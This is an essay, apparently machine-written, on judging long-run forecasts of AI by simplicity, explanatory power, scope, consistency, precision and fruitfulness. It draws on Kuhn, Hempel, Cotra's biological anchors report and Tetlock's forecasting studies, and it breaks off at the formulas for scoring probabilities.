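# Judging forecasts of the long-run future by simplicity, explanatory power, scope, consistency, precision and fruitfulness

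## The six criteria and the kinds of claim they would judge

In the philosophy of science, an epistemic virtue is a quality of a theory, such as simplicity or broad scope, that people take as a reason to accept it. Scientists rely on these qualities when the data alone do not settle which of two theories is better. People who argue about the distant future rely on them too, and have less other evidence to use, because the events that would settle the argument have not happened yet.

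Suppose one person expects machines to do nearly all paid work by 2060, while another expects artificial intelligence to be useful but leave most jobs to people. No outcome will settle their disagreement for decades. The first person objects that the second's view is complicated, since it seems to need a separate obstacle for every occupation. The second replies that the first has not explained how machines would get that far, and that "nearly all" is too vague to check. Scientists raise the same kinds of objection against theories. Philosophers and forecasters disagree about whether such objections also give a reason to think a forecast less likely to come true.

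One such dispute took place in late 2021, when Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who study the risks of advanced AI, argued in writing about how abruptly AI would become powerful. Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky had predicted, around 2008 to 2015, what AI systems would be able to do before they reached general intelligence. Yudkowsky could think of no particular predictions, and said his model of the future did not lead him to expect to know such things. He complained that people find a smooth, simple story of AI plausible only because they do not know the real story. The two then struggled to find a test whose result they would predict differently. Yudkowsky allowed that a later language model might debate an economics professor competently by reusing arguments it had read, and still be unable to do science. Ngo thought this position was reasonable but made opposing predictions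 harder to find.

### Kuhn's list and two additions

Most discussions of the criteria go back to a list of five characteristics of a good theory that the historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave in his 1973 lecture *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*. Kuhn did not claim that the list was complete.

- An accurate theory has consequences that agree with existing experiments and observations.
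- A consistent theory contradicts neither itself (internal consistency) nor other accepted theories about related matters (external consistency).
- A theory of broad scope has consequences well beyond the observations that prompted it.
- A simple theory brings order to phenomena that would otherwise look separate and confused.
- A fruitful theory leads researchers to new phenomena, or to unnoticed relations among known ones.

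Later authors added to these criteria. *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues* (Zukerman, 2024) collects the lists that philosophers and cognitive scientists have drawn up since the 1940s, and two of the additions, explanatory power and precision, matter for forecasts. A theory has explanatory power when it makes an observation less surprising than it would otherwise be. Authors use "precision" to mean different things. Zukerman classes one philosopher's "precision" with accuracy and another's with the adequacy of a theory's causal account. For forecasts, the useful sense is closer to what the philosophers Quine and Ullian called refutability, which requires that some imaginable event would be enough to refute the hypothesis. A precise forecast gives a narrow range, so many conceivable outcomes would count against it.

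Kuhn thought accuracy the most nearly decisive of his five criteria. A forecast about 2060 cannot yet be fully judged on accuracy, because it may fit the past well but the observation that matters most is decades away. Removing accuracy leaves simplicity, scope, consistency and fruitfulness, and the two additions, explanatory power and precision, bring the total to six.

Kuhn attached two warnings to his list. People can apply the same criterion differently without being mistaken, and the criteria often conflict. He illustrated both with the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy, which had the earth at the centre, and that of Copernicus, which had the sun there. The two systems were about equally simple when judged by the labour of computing a planet's position, which working astronomers had good reason to care about. Copernicus's system was simpler when judged by the number of circles needed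 to account for the rough features of planetary motion, such as the apparent backward loops, because it used one circle per planet and Ptolemy's used two. External consistency favoured Ptolemy, because a stationary earth was part of the physics that explained falling stones and water pumps. Accuracy did not settle the choice, since by Kuhn's account the Copernican system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died.

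Even when accuracy is the only criterion, each of two rival theories can do better than the other on some facts. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which the older phlogiston theory had scarcely tried to do, but only the phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Chemists had to decide which of these facts mattered more, and Kuhn held that they could disagree about this without breaking any rule of good science.

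Both warnings apply almost unchanged to the argument about 2060. A forecaster who extends a trend in computing power needs one assumption, that the trend will continue. A forecaster who expects AI to spread through the economy as earlier machines did also needs one, that AI resembles those machines. Each can call the other's view more complicated, so a bystander can't use simplicity to decide who is right.

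### Reasons to believe and reasons to use

Kuhn concluded that the criteria influence a choice of theory without dictating it, so he called them values. Norton (2012), in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, objects that this leaves out the main question, whether a theory that meets the criteria is any closer to the truth. That question is easy to answer for internal consistency, since a theory that contradicts itself must contain at least one falsehood, but hard for simplicity or scope. Kuhn declined to answer it because he thought that would amount to solving the problem of induction, the problem of explaining what justifies reasoning from past cases to new ones. Norton thinks Kuhn could have taken a middle course and tried to show that a criterion leads toward the truth in some cases, without claiming a rule for all of them. That case-by-case approach seems right for forecasts.

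In a 1980 book, as Zukerman summarises it, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen distinguished epistemic virtues, which concern how well a theory fits the world, from pragmatic virtues, which give reasons to prefer a theory whether or not it is true. He counted consistency and agreement with the data as epistemic. He counted three of the six criteria as pragmatic: simplicity, scope and explanatory power.

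In *Glymour on Evidence and Explanation*, van Fraassen argues for a closely related division between reasons to accept a theory and reasons to believe it. A theory that contains all the information in another, plus some more, cannot be more likely to be true, because it can be wrong in more ways. A feature gives a reason for belief only if it makes the theory more likely to be true. So where explanation consists in extra information, explanatory power is a reason to accept a theory but generally not an added reason to believe it. Clark Glymour, whom van Fraassen was answering, held that explanation does give a reason for belief.

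The argument depends on distinguishing acceptance from belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains that, for van Fraassen, a scientist who accepts a theory believes it is right about everything observable and commits to working within it. That commitment can have practical reasons. Likewise, a government department might plan around a simple forecast because its staff can understand it and revise it quickly. That is a sensible reason to use the forecast, but it doesn't make the forecast more likely to be right about 2060.

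"Epistemic virtue" in the broad sense covers all six criteria, but van Fraassen uses "epistemic" more narrowly, for only those that bear on truth. In another branch of philosophy, "epistemic virtue" means a character trait such as open-mindedness, but this report does not use it that way. Norton would drop both "virtue" and "value", because they suggest things that people prize for their own sake and may choose as they please. He prefers "criterion", which leaves open whether the criterion works.

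### Kinds of claim about the future

A forecast is a claim that something will happen, with a date, quantity or probability attached. A conditional forecast is a claim about what will happen if a stated condition holds. A scenario describes a course of events and presents it as possible or plausible, with or without a probability.

Arguments about AI mix these freely. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, proposed defining a prediction as anything that constrains our expectation of the future, which covers most of them. Under this definition, "if A, then B" is a prediction, and so is the statement that nobody will ever build a perpetual motion machine. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, counted every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction and sorted them into four types. The table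 gives one of their examples for each type and adds exploratory engineering, which uses known physics to work out what a technology that can't yet be built could do.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline or outcome | A machine will pass the Turing test, by passing for human in conversation, by 2000 | The year ends and no machine has passed |
| Scenario | Once AI matches human ability and costs little to duplicate and operate, most ordinary people will lose their jobs | Such an AI exists and most people keep their jobs |
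| Plan | Engineers can build AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan | Someone carries out the plan and it fails |
| Issue or metastatement | Nobody can build AI without a fundamentally new understanding of knowledge | Someone builds it without one |
| Exploratory engineering | Known physics permits a computer far smaller and faster than any that factories can now make | A calculation shows that the design would break a physical law |

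Only the timeline has a date on which everyone can check it. A scenario whose condition never holds goes untested, and so does a plan that nobody tries. The table also uses "scenario" more narrowly than usual. Armstrong and colleagues mean an if-then claim, a conditional forecast in the terms above, whereas a planner who writes three scenarios for 2060 may assert none of them. Virmajoki's *The shining*, a paper on the philosophy of futures studies, describes the resulting friction between researchers in that field, many of whom write several scenarios to reflect uncertainty, and policy-makers, who often want a single reliable forecast.

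Some claims need clarifying before anyone can tell what they rule out. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of a certain sentence about itself, one that Gödel's theorem shows it cannot prove. His argument sets no specific limit on what a machine could do, so it is hard to see what observation would refute it. Armstrong and colleagues extract a weaker claim from it, that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AIs. This claim is testable and more likely to be true, but it excludes far fewer futures than the original seemed to. They also find Stephen Omohundro's essay on the drives that advanced AIs would have much better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must happen. A critic who doesn't first settle which kind of claim is being made may fault a warning for failing to prove that something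 will happen.

### What sets the long run apart

Weather forecasters learn by the next day whether it rained, but someone who forecasts AI in 2060 will wait decades for the result and may not live to see it. Armstrong and colleagues report from earlier research that experts' judgement is much worse when feedback comes late or never. They also examined a database of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, made between 1950 and 2012. Excluding dates beyond 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 for non-experts'. Over a third of all the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years ahead of the time of writing. Given such a wide spread, most of the predictors must have been wrong by many years, though the spread does not show which ones. The data stop in 2012, so they do not show whether forecasters have improved since.

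History also happens only once, and it holds few events comparable to the arrival of a new kind of intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson tried to date the next great economic transformation from the timing of a very short series of earlier ones, in brain size, hunting, agriculture and industry. Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea by imagining small changes to history. If Europe had lacked large coal reserves, for instance, industry might have come much later, and the pattern would have given a different date. They found that changes of this kind were much less likely to disrupt Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Forecasts can also affect the outcome, as when a warning leads people to prevent what it warns of.

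How good a forecast looks when it is made can be a poor guide to its accuracy, though readers may rely on it because outcomes are so slow to arrive. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, came from leading experts who had broken the problem into parts and sketched simple models of some of them. They thought a selected group could make a significant advance in a single summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in the field, predicted in 1965 that the optimism of the day would fade. Armstrong and colleagues judge that by all reasonable measures the Dartmouth forecast should have been the more reliable, but Dreyfus was right. Two famous cases prove little in general, and expertise and careful decomposition are not among the six criteria. But a reader could have seen these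 merits at the time, and judging by them would have meant trusting the wrong forecast.

There are four competing views of what the six criteria are worth in these conditions. Some hold that a forecast is much like a scientific theory, so simplicity, explanatory power and the rest support it as they would a theory in physics. Others trust only measured accuracy, and ask for a record of past forecasts scored against what happened. Defenders of non-predictive work, such as scenarios and exploratory engineering, say that it needs its own standards. For example, Virmajoki (2026), in *The Greatest Mystery of Futures Studies*, holds that the proper object of futures studies is a structured space of possibilities. Norton argues that the criteria add no support of their own, because wherever simplicity seems to favour a claim, the support comes from background facts about the case.

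## The view that forecasts can be judged like scientific theories

Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2060 against what happens, but a critic can check the beliefs behind it. Someone who expects machines to do nearly all paid work by then must have beliefs about what makes machines more capable, how fast their costs fall and why firms buy them. Those beliefs also have implications for the past and present. If those implications match the evidence, the argument goes, a forecast that follows from the beliefs deserves some of the confidence we place in them.

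Astronomers already reason this way. They publish the dates of eclipses decades ahead, and people trust the dates because the mechanics behind them has passed so many other tests. No theory of technology is nearly as well tested. Defenders of the view can accept this and still argue that a weaker theory lends a forecast some support, and that scientists' criteria will help show which of two weak theories is better.

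Researchers in other fields also study things they cannot observe. In *The shining*, Virmajoki points out that historians study events no living person saw and evolutionary biologists reconstruct processes millions of years old, both from indirect evidence. The comparison is limited because 2060 has left no traces like the bones of extinct animals, so any evidence about it has to come through a theory that connects it to things that have already happened.

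### Explanation and prediction

The philosopher Carl Hempel gave an exact account of how a theory could make that connection. According to Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), one basic type of explanation is an argument whose premises are particular facts and general laws, and whose conclusion describes the event to be explained:

$$C_1, \dots, C_k,\ L_1, \dots, L_r \ \vdash\ E$$

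Here the C's are the facts, the L's are the laws, and E follows logically from them. The argument explains E by showing that, given those facts and laws, E was to be expected. Someone who has the premises before the event can use the same argument to predict it.

One of his examples is the water pump. Galileo had wondered why a lift pump cannot raise water more than about 34 feet. His pupil Torricelli proposed that air has weight and that its pressure on the well pushes water up the pipe until the column of water presses down as hard as the air does. Mercury is about 14 times as heavy as water, so on this theory air should hold up a column of mercury a little under two and a half feet tall. Torricelli tried it, and it did. The theory also implied that the column would be shorter at high altitude, where less air lies overhead, and Pascal's brother-in-law confirmed this by carrying a mercury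 barometer up a mountain. Torricelli's theory, devised to explain a pump, had correctly predicted the behavior of an instrument that nobody had yet built.

Hempel held that evidence supports an explanation to the extent that it supports the premises. The same goes for a prediction, and probability theory makes the point exact. If some premises together entail a forecast, the forecast is at least as probable as the premises are jointly. A theory can therefore support a forecast, but the support can be weak. If a forecast needs six independent premises and each has a 90% chance of being true, their joint probability is only about 53%. That is the forecast's minimum probability, since it could also come true for some other reason.

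Hempel also noticed that one of the premises always concerns the future. An astronomer who predicts the position of Mars assumes that no unexpected comet will hit it before the predicted date, which is a safe assumption. A forecast about AI in 2060 has to assume that, for more than thirty years, no war will stop chip production, no law will halt the research and no unforeseen method will replace the present ones. A theory of technological change could fit the past perfectly and still give no reason to believe this.

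Philosophers call the claim that explanation and prediction share one logical form the symmetry thesis. Heather Douglas, in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009), traces how they turned against it. Hempel and Paul Oppenheim had written in 1948 that an explanation is not fully adequate unless someone could have used it in time to predict the event. The main objection is that each can occur without the other. A falling barometer lets people predict rain but does not explain the rain. In the other direction, Michael Scriven argued in 1959 that evolutionary biologists explain without predicting, and N. R. Hanson argued the same year that quantum mechanics explains single events that it does not allow anyone to predict. By the late 1960s most philosophers had given the thesis up. (Some of the dispute was about words. A comment on a later round of it, *Not All Explanations Predict Satisfactorily,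 and Not All Good Predictions Explain*, argues that nobody can settle the matter without first saying what "prediction" means.)

A trend line may work like a barometer, which predicts the weather without explaining it, so a forecaster who can't explain a trend in AI may still be right to extend it. The other half of the objection, that a good explanation may not yield predictions, is a bigger problem for the idea of inherited support. A historian could explain very well why electric motors took decades to spread through factories, and the explanation might not help anyone predict how long AI will take.

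Douglas proposes a looser link between explanation and prediction than the symmetry thesis does. On her view, an explanation need not have been able to predict the event it explains, but it must help people make new, testable predictions. Kipling's story of how the leopard got its spots fails because nothing testable follows from it. Evolutionary theory passes easily, since geologists can use it to predict which fossils they will find in rocks of a given age. She also counts a claim as a prediction whenever the person making it does not know the answer, even if the event is long past. This matters for long-run forecasts because a researcher with a theory of how AI will spread by 2060 can use it this year to predict what an unexamined archive will show about the spread of tractors, and then check.

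The alternative is accommodation, or fitting a theory to evidence already known. Douglas agrees with the philosopher Peter Lipton that accommodation deserves less trust because a theorist who knows the answer may have fudged the theory to get it. But Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, report considerable disagreement about how much a successful new prediction adds to a theory's support.

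### Two versions from futures studies

The sociologist Wendell Bell brought a view of this kind, which he called critical realism, into futures studies in the 1990s with his *Foundations of Futures Studies*. It holds that the world does not depend on what people think of it, and that people can have good reasons for a belief about it without being able to prove the belief. A belief is reasonable if it has survived serious attempts to refute it. Applying this to forecasts, Bell held that evidence and argument can make a forecast "presumptively true" before its date arrives, but that only the event makes it "terminally" true or false.

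The two verdicts can differ even if no one reasoned badly. Suppose engineers warn that a dam will fail within ten years, and the owners strengthen it. The warning was presumptively true but terminally false, because the owners believed it. Bell called this a self-altering prophecy, a term Virmajoki quotes from Bell's list of the field's shared concepts. If we judged forecasts only by outcomes, we would count the engineers' warning as a mistake, which is perhaps the best argument for judging the theory as well.

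Virmajoki applied the idea of inherited support to science itself in an earlier essay, *Future of Science. How to Build and Assess Scenarios?* (2021). He uses a theory of how science develops to lay out what could happen next, and judges the result partly by how well history supports the theory. On Kuhn's theory, a shared framework governs a field until it fails to solve important problems, and a revolution follows. Applied to the proposed successor to CERN's Large Hadron Collider, the theory suggests a future in which the new machine finds nothing and physicists start to look for new foundations. This example also exposes a gap in Kuhn's theory, which does not make clear whether failure alone would bring on the revolution or whether it would also take new experimental results that don't fit the framework.

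According to the essay, support from history has its own weaknesses. Scholars can pick the episodes that suit them, tell the same episode in more than one way, and agree on the facts while drawing different lessons. Virmajoki responds by ranking the theories without discarding the lower-ranked ones, because one of them may show a possibility that the top-ranked theory misses. Someone who wants a single date for the arrival of advanced AI can't easily do this, but a forecaster who gives probabilities can spread them over several theories.

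The essay also discusses the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's argument that no one can predict a radically new concept, since describing it well enough to predict it would amount to inventing it. For example, nobody in 2020 could have described the new algorithms that would improve AI by 2025 without already having them. Virmajoki replies that other questions about future science can still be studied. The backers of fusion experiments cannot know whether fusion will be profitable, but they can reasonably expect to find out from the experiments. Similarly, a forecaster can estimate how fast algorithms will improve without knowing what the improvements will be. The estimate is then based on past rates and does not explain what discoveries would sustain them.

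In *The shining*, Virmajoki widens this into a programme for a philosophy of futures studies. He wants philosophers to ask how the field works in practice, what tensions it faces, how its approaches can be justified, how new ones might develop, what its core concepts are, and whether those concepts fit together. He also warns against imposing outside criteria on a field. Twentieth-century philosophers of science tried to state what all science has in common, and he thinks they failed because they did not look closely enough at what scientists in different fields do. A method needs to be justified relative to its goal, so the lack of a precise forecast is no argument against a study of cultural attitudes that was not meant to produce one.

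If futures work should be judged by its own aims, then not every piece of it should be judged against a list that Kuhn drew up with physics and chemistry in mind. Forecasts are still open to criticism, because a person who gives a 50% chance of some event by 2050 aims to be right about it, and a critic who asks for reasons is judging them by that aim. Kuhn's criteria still need to be adapted, since simplicity may not mean the same thing in a forecast of the economy as it does in a planetary theory.

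### Which criteria could support a forecast

Kuhn treated his criteria as a single group, which scientists weigh differently. Douglas argues in *The Value of Cognitive Values* (2013) that sorting the criteria removes much of the apparent conflict among them. She divides them into minimum conditions that any theory must meet, pragmatic criteria that make a theory easier or more productive to work with, and criteria that give real assurance that the theory is right. Her sorting depends partly on whether a criterion describes the theory itself or its relation to the evidence.

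A forecast must be internally consistent, but consistency does very little to show that it is true, since any number of false forecasts are consistent. Simplicity, scope and explanatory power are harder to classify because each can describe either a theory considered alone or its relation to evidence. For example, a theory meant to cover the spread of every technology since the steam engine has enormous scope when considered alone, even if it is false. If researchers then check it against forty technologies and it fits thirty-five, it has scope in relation to evidence, and a wrong theory would have been unlikely to fit so many. Similarly, a short formula is easy to use whether or not it is true, but one that fits a long and varied record is unlikely to do so by luck.

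So the criteria that describe a theory's relation to evidence are the ones that could support a forecast. Those that describe the theory alone help researchers identify which theories are promising for further research. Douglas compares two accounts of a rise in global temperature. "Something in the planet's conditions is changing" is very likely true and almost useless. An account of how greenhouse gases trap heat is less certain, but it gives researchers far more to test. In her view, explanatory power, scope and simplicity don't in themselves warrant belief.

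Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) trust the criteria more. *Evaluating Explanations*, their paper on explaining the inner workings of neural networks, makes much the same distinction between qualities of an explanation alone and qualities that depend on data, but calls both kinds reliable indicators of truth. It also defines each quality mathematically, which makes it easier to turn the criteria into questions about a forecast.

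| Criterion | Question to put to a forecast | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | How many assumptions could the forecaster have adjusted, and how much evidence did they have to fit? | Several adjustable assumptions and little to fit |
| Explanatory power | Does the proposed mechanism make past change less surprising? | It would have fitted the opposite history equally well |
| Scope | Which known cases does it cover, besides those that suggested it? | None, or none that anyone has checked |
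| Consistency | Do the assumptions contradict each other, or contradict well-established findings? | One input departs from the best measurement without a good reason |
| Precision | Which outcomes, by which dates, would count against it? | Nothing before the final date |
| Fruitfulness | What tests, findings or better decisions has it led to? | People repeat it but do nothing with it |

Simplicity needs the most care because different measures of it can rank the same two explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three: the number of things an explanation assumes to exist, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest computer program that would generate it. For a forecast, the number of adjustable assumptions seems the most useful count, because a forecaster can use each one to reach a date they already had in mind. The physicist David Deutsch proposes a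 related criterion, that good explanations should be hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make this exact by scoring an explanation on its fit to the data minus its complexity, and calling it hard to vary if no small edit would raise the score. The equivalent worry about a forecast is that someone could change an assumption and move the date by twenty years while fitting the known facts just as well. Whether simpler forecasts come true more often is a separate, empirical question.

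They define precision as the average log-probability that an explanation would give to the data if the explanation were true. Suppose two forecasters each give a range of years for an event. One spreads the probability evenly over 40 years, so each year gets 1/40 and the forecast scores about −3.7, the natural logarithm of 1/40. The other spreads it evenly over four years and scores about −1.4, so the second forecast is more precise. Neither score depends on when the event happens. Adding detail to a forecast makes it riskier, and the second forecaster may be wrong despite the higher score.

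To assess scope, they compare the joint probability an explanation gives to several observations with the product of the probabilities it gives to each. Suppose a theory holds that the cost of any manufactured device falls as factories make more of it. It might give a 50% chance to a steep fall in the price of solar panels and a 50% chance to a steep fall in the price of batteries. If the two events were unrelated, the chance of both would be 25%. If the theory gives 40% to both, it connects the two cases. A forecaster who uses one theory for panels and another for batteries gets no credit for connecting them.

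They define fruitfulness as the probability an explanation gives to data that were not available when someone devised it. This is similar to how engineers test a machine-learning model on examples that were not in its training data. The definition is narrower than Kuhn's idea, and it doesn't count whether a forecast improves decisions, which is often why people make forecasts.

### A worked case: the biological anchors report

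In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, circulated a long draft report on when transformative AI would arrive. She defined transformative AI as AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The report was probably the most influential forecast of its kind for some years. It is well suited to testing the criteria because Cotra stated nearly all of her assumptions as numbers, and some of them were about years that have now passed.

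She asked how much computation it would take to train such a system, and when somebody could afford it. She used biology to estimate the amount. Earlier work at Open Philanthropy had suggested that the human brain does the equivalent of roughly 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, and she assumed that a transformative system would need about ten times as many to run. To estimate the computation needed for training, she used six reference points, or anchors, and gave each a weight.

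| Anchor | What it takes as a guide to the computation needed for training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain does between birth and adulthood | 5% |
| Short horizon | Trends in machine learning, if each unit of feedback takes seconds to minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, if it takes up to several days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, if it takes weeks to years | 15% |
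| Genome | The same trends, for a system with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems did over the history of animal life | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the chance that all six anchors were too low. The anchors span many orders of magnitude. A brain running at 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, does 10^24 operations, which Cotra then adjusted upward. The evolution anchor was about 10^41 operations.

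She converted these amounts of computation into dates by adding three trends. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Hardware would deliver about 10^17 operations per dollar in 2020, and this would double every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years until it reached about 1% of a large country's economy. The probability of transformative AI by a given year was then the share of her distribution covering amounts of computation that someone could afford by that year. This was about 15% by 2036 and 50% by about 2050.

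Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, published in December 2021. He argued that brains and computer programs use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. A program's needs depend on which algorithms people have found, and a discovery can change them abruptly. He pointed to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 had used an estimate of the brain's computing power to predict human-level machines by about 2010. He also thought Cotra's median was too late. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied that the anchors were more useful as loose bounds than as a description of how anyone would build such a system.

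Cotra revised her forecast in August 2022, moving her median from about 2050 to about 2040 and raising her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%. She did so partly because she had lowered the bar for the AI required, since AI that could automate AI research might be enough to transform the world soon afterwards. She also thought it more likely that training on short tasks would suffice. Finally, she had found a mistake in her figure for hardware in 2020, which relied on an ageing chip at public rental prices and which she now thought was too low by a factor of nearly ten.

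Her assumption about algorithms fared worse. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues, several of them at Epoch AI, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance had been halving about every eight months. Over five years, a halving time of two and a half years reduces the computation needed by a factor of four, while a halving time of eight months reduces it by a factor of about 180. The estimate concerns text prediction, not transformative AI, but its whole uncertainty range, roughly five to fourteen months, is well below two years. Scott Alexander, who had written about the report when it was new, judged in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that many of its premises had held up well, and that its median was too late mainly because of its figure for algorithmic progress.

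Raw computation came out close to the forecast because two errors largely cancelled. A billion dollars at the report's prices for 2025 buys about 4 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations and cost around half a billion dollars. Hardware was cheaper than Cotra had assumed and spending was lower, so checking only the total would miss both errors.

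None of this settles the headline forecast, because 2050 is still a long way off and a median of 2040 is also only a forecast. But events have tested the inputs, and a critic can ask which of the six criteria would have pointed to the bad ones in 2020.

The test of simplicity would have given readers a general reason to doubt the forecast. The central comparison, between what training requires and what someone can pay for, is very simple, but the report has six anchors, six weights, several ranges of feedback time and three trends. Moving weight from the long-horizon anchor to the short one brings the median forward by years and contradicts no known fact, so the forecast was easy to vary. But counting assumptions does not show which one is wrong, and the worst assumption, a steady rate of improvement, was among the simplest in the report.

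Judging the report by its explanatory power worked somewhat better. Yudkowsky in effect complained that the report had no mechanism connecting brains to programs, and he was right that the trouble lay with algorithms. But he expected new ideas to make such calculations obsolete, whereas the improvement that Ho and colleagues measured came within the general approach Cotra had assumed, which was to train ever larger neural networks. Her report also lacked a theory of what sets the pace of algorithmic progress. A critic could have noticed this gap in 2020, but could not have known whether the true pace was faster or slower than she supposed.

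On scope, the best evidence against the method was Moravec's forecast, which gave too early a date. A reader who learned from his case that arguments from the brain's computing power tend to underestimate the difficulty would have moved Cotra's median later, but the measured errors in algorithms and hardware both call for an earlier one.

The report was more precise about its inputs than about its, overall forecast. Its overall distribution spread across most of the century, so almost nothing that happened in the 2020s could have refuted it. But anyone can check the price per operation in 2020 or whether there was a billion-dollar training run by 2025, which is how Cotra and others found the errors so soon. This precision did not help anyone spot the errors beforehand, but it did make the forecast correctable. The report was also fruitful by most standards, even though one of its main numbers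 was badly off. Tom Davidson built on it in 2023 to model how quickly AI might go from automating some jobs to automating nearly all of them, and arguments over its inputs gave people a reason to measure them.

External consistency came closest to catching the error in advance. Earlier in 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI had reported that algorithmic progress in image recognition was halving the computation needed to match a well-known 2012 system about every 16 months. Cotra knew the result but chose a slower rate, partly because researchers could work directly on the image-recognition benchmark, whereas nobody could yet train and test a transformative system. That reason was sensible, and many careful readers in 2020 would have accepted it. Still, checking each input against the best available measurement would have singled out the input that turned out to be wrong and suggested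 the right direction for correcting it. On Norton's account, the measurement itself is the evidence against Cotra's rate, and consistency as a general quality of forecasts adds nothing to it.

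## The view that only measured accuracy counts

In 2020, a careful reader of Cotra's report could have applied most of the six criteria and still missed her worst assumption. Researchers who run forecasting tournaments, in which people compete to give the most accurate probabilities, would expect this. They treat the six criteria as guesses about what makes a forecast accurate. They argue that until someone has compared many forecasts with their results, a good explanation may be evidence only of its author's skill at explaining.

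The psychologist Philip Tetlock came to this view in the 1980s while following the argument over the Soviet Union. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock* he recalls that liberals feared President Reagan would drive the Soviet leaders back towards Stalinism, while conservatives thought the system could not change. Nobody expected reforms as radical as Gorbachev's, and neither camp foresaw that they would end in the country's collapse. Afterwards both camps had explanations that made the collapse look unsurprising. Conservatives said Reagan's pressure had won the Cold War, and liberals said the Soviet economy had been failing anyway.

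Douglas would fault both explanations unless they led to new, testable predictions. Tetlock goes further and wants somebody to count how many of the predictions come true. Loose wording makes that difficult. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, point out that "might happen" can mean anything from a 10% to a 90% chance. A forecaster whose prediction has not come true can also say that the event almost happened, or that it will happen eventually. *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of “Superforecasting”* includes an ancient example from the Roman physician Galen, who wrote that everyone who drank a certain remedy soon recovered, except those it did not help.

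### What Tetlock found about experts

Tetlock published his first large study in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Over nearly twenty years he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives more than 82,000, probably because it counts each outcome of a question separately. According to Collins's review of the book, *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, each question had three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert divided ten points among them according to how likely each seemed.

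The experts typically had a doctorate and had worked in their field for 12 years on average. They did barely better than someone who gives each outcome a one-third chance. They easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, a result that people who cite the book often leave out. But they did worse than a simple rule that predicts the recent past will continue, and much worse than more sophisticated statistical models. Neither long experience nor forecasting within their own specialty made them noticeably more accurate. In Tetlock's rough summary, events that experts were 85% sure of happened about 65% to 70% of the time.

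The experts' style of thinking did affect their accuracy. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's names for two types of thinker. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while foxes know many small things and combine them even when they conflict. Foxes forecast more accurately. According to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, the predictions of the best foxes explained 20% of the variance in outcomes and those of the worst hedgehogs less than 7%, though comparing the best with the worst exaggerates the typical gap. Hedgehogs did worse inside their own field than outside it. Foxes also learned more from surprises. Collins reports that they shifted their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

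This result gives some reason to doubt that broad scope is a sign of truth, because a hedgehog's big idea has very broad scope. A theory that seems to cover everything may also make the person who holds it more confident and slower to notice mistakes. But Tetlock sorted people by how they think and did not grade their theories, so the result is only indirect evidence about scope. It is even weaker evidence against simplicity, since the extrapolation rule that beat the experts was about as simple as a forecasting rule can be. The hedgehogs' ideas also had some value, since the average of all their forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts and more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs. This suggests that their errors pointed in different directions and partly cancelled.

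The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock's questions were hard and that the three fixed answers helped the random guesser by ruling out absurd predictions. The experts also had little reason to try hard, because Tetlock had promised them anonymity and offered no prize. Tetlock and colleagues accept that the study did not bring out people's best performance.

From 2011, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government research agency, paid five teams to compete at forecasting oil prices, elections and wars. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. It randomly assigned its forecasters to different conditions to measure what improved accuracy. Training in probability improved accuracy by about 10%, and so did working in teams or prediction markets. Better statistical methods for combining the forecasts added another 35%. Each year the project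 also picked out its top 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters. They did just as well the following year, so their success was not mainly luck.

People who hold this view would like someone to test the six criteria in the same way. A researcher could ask half the forecasters to prefer the explanation with the fewest assumptions, give the other half no such instruction, and compare the two groups' scores. If the first group did better, simplicity would count as a reason to believe a forecast, at least on questions of that type.

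### How to score a probability

A single result cannot show that a forecast of 70% was wrong, but a formula can grade it, and the grades become informative when many forecasts are averaged. Let $p$ be the probability that the forecaster gives to an event, and let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The two most common formulas for yes-or-no questions are the Brier score and the logarithmic score:

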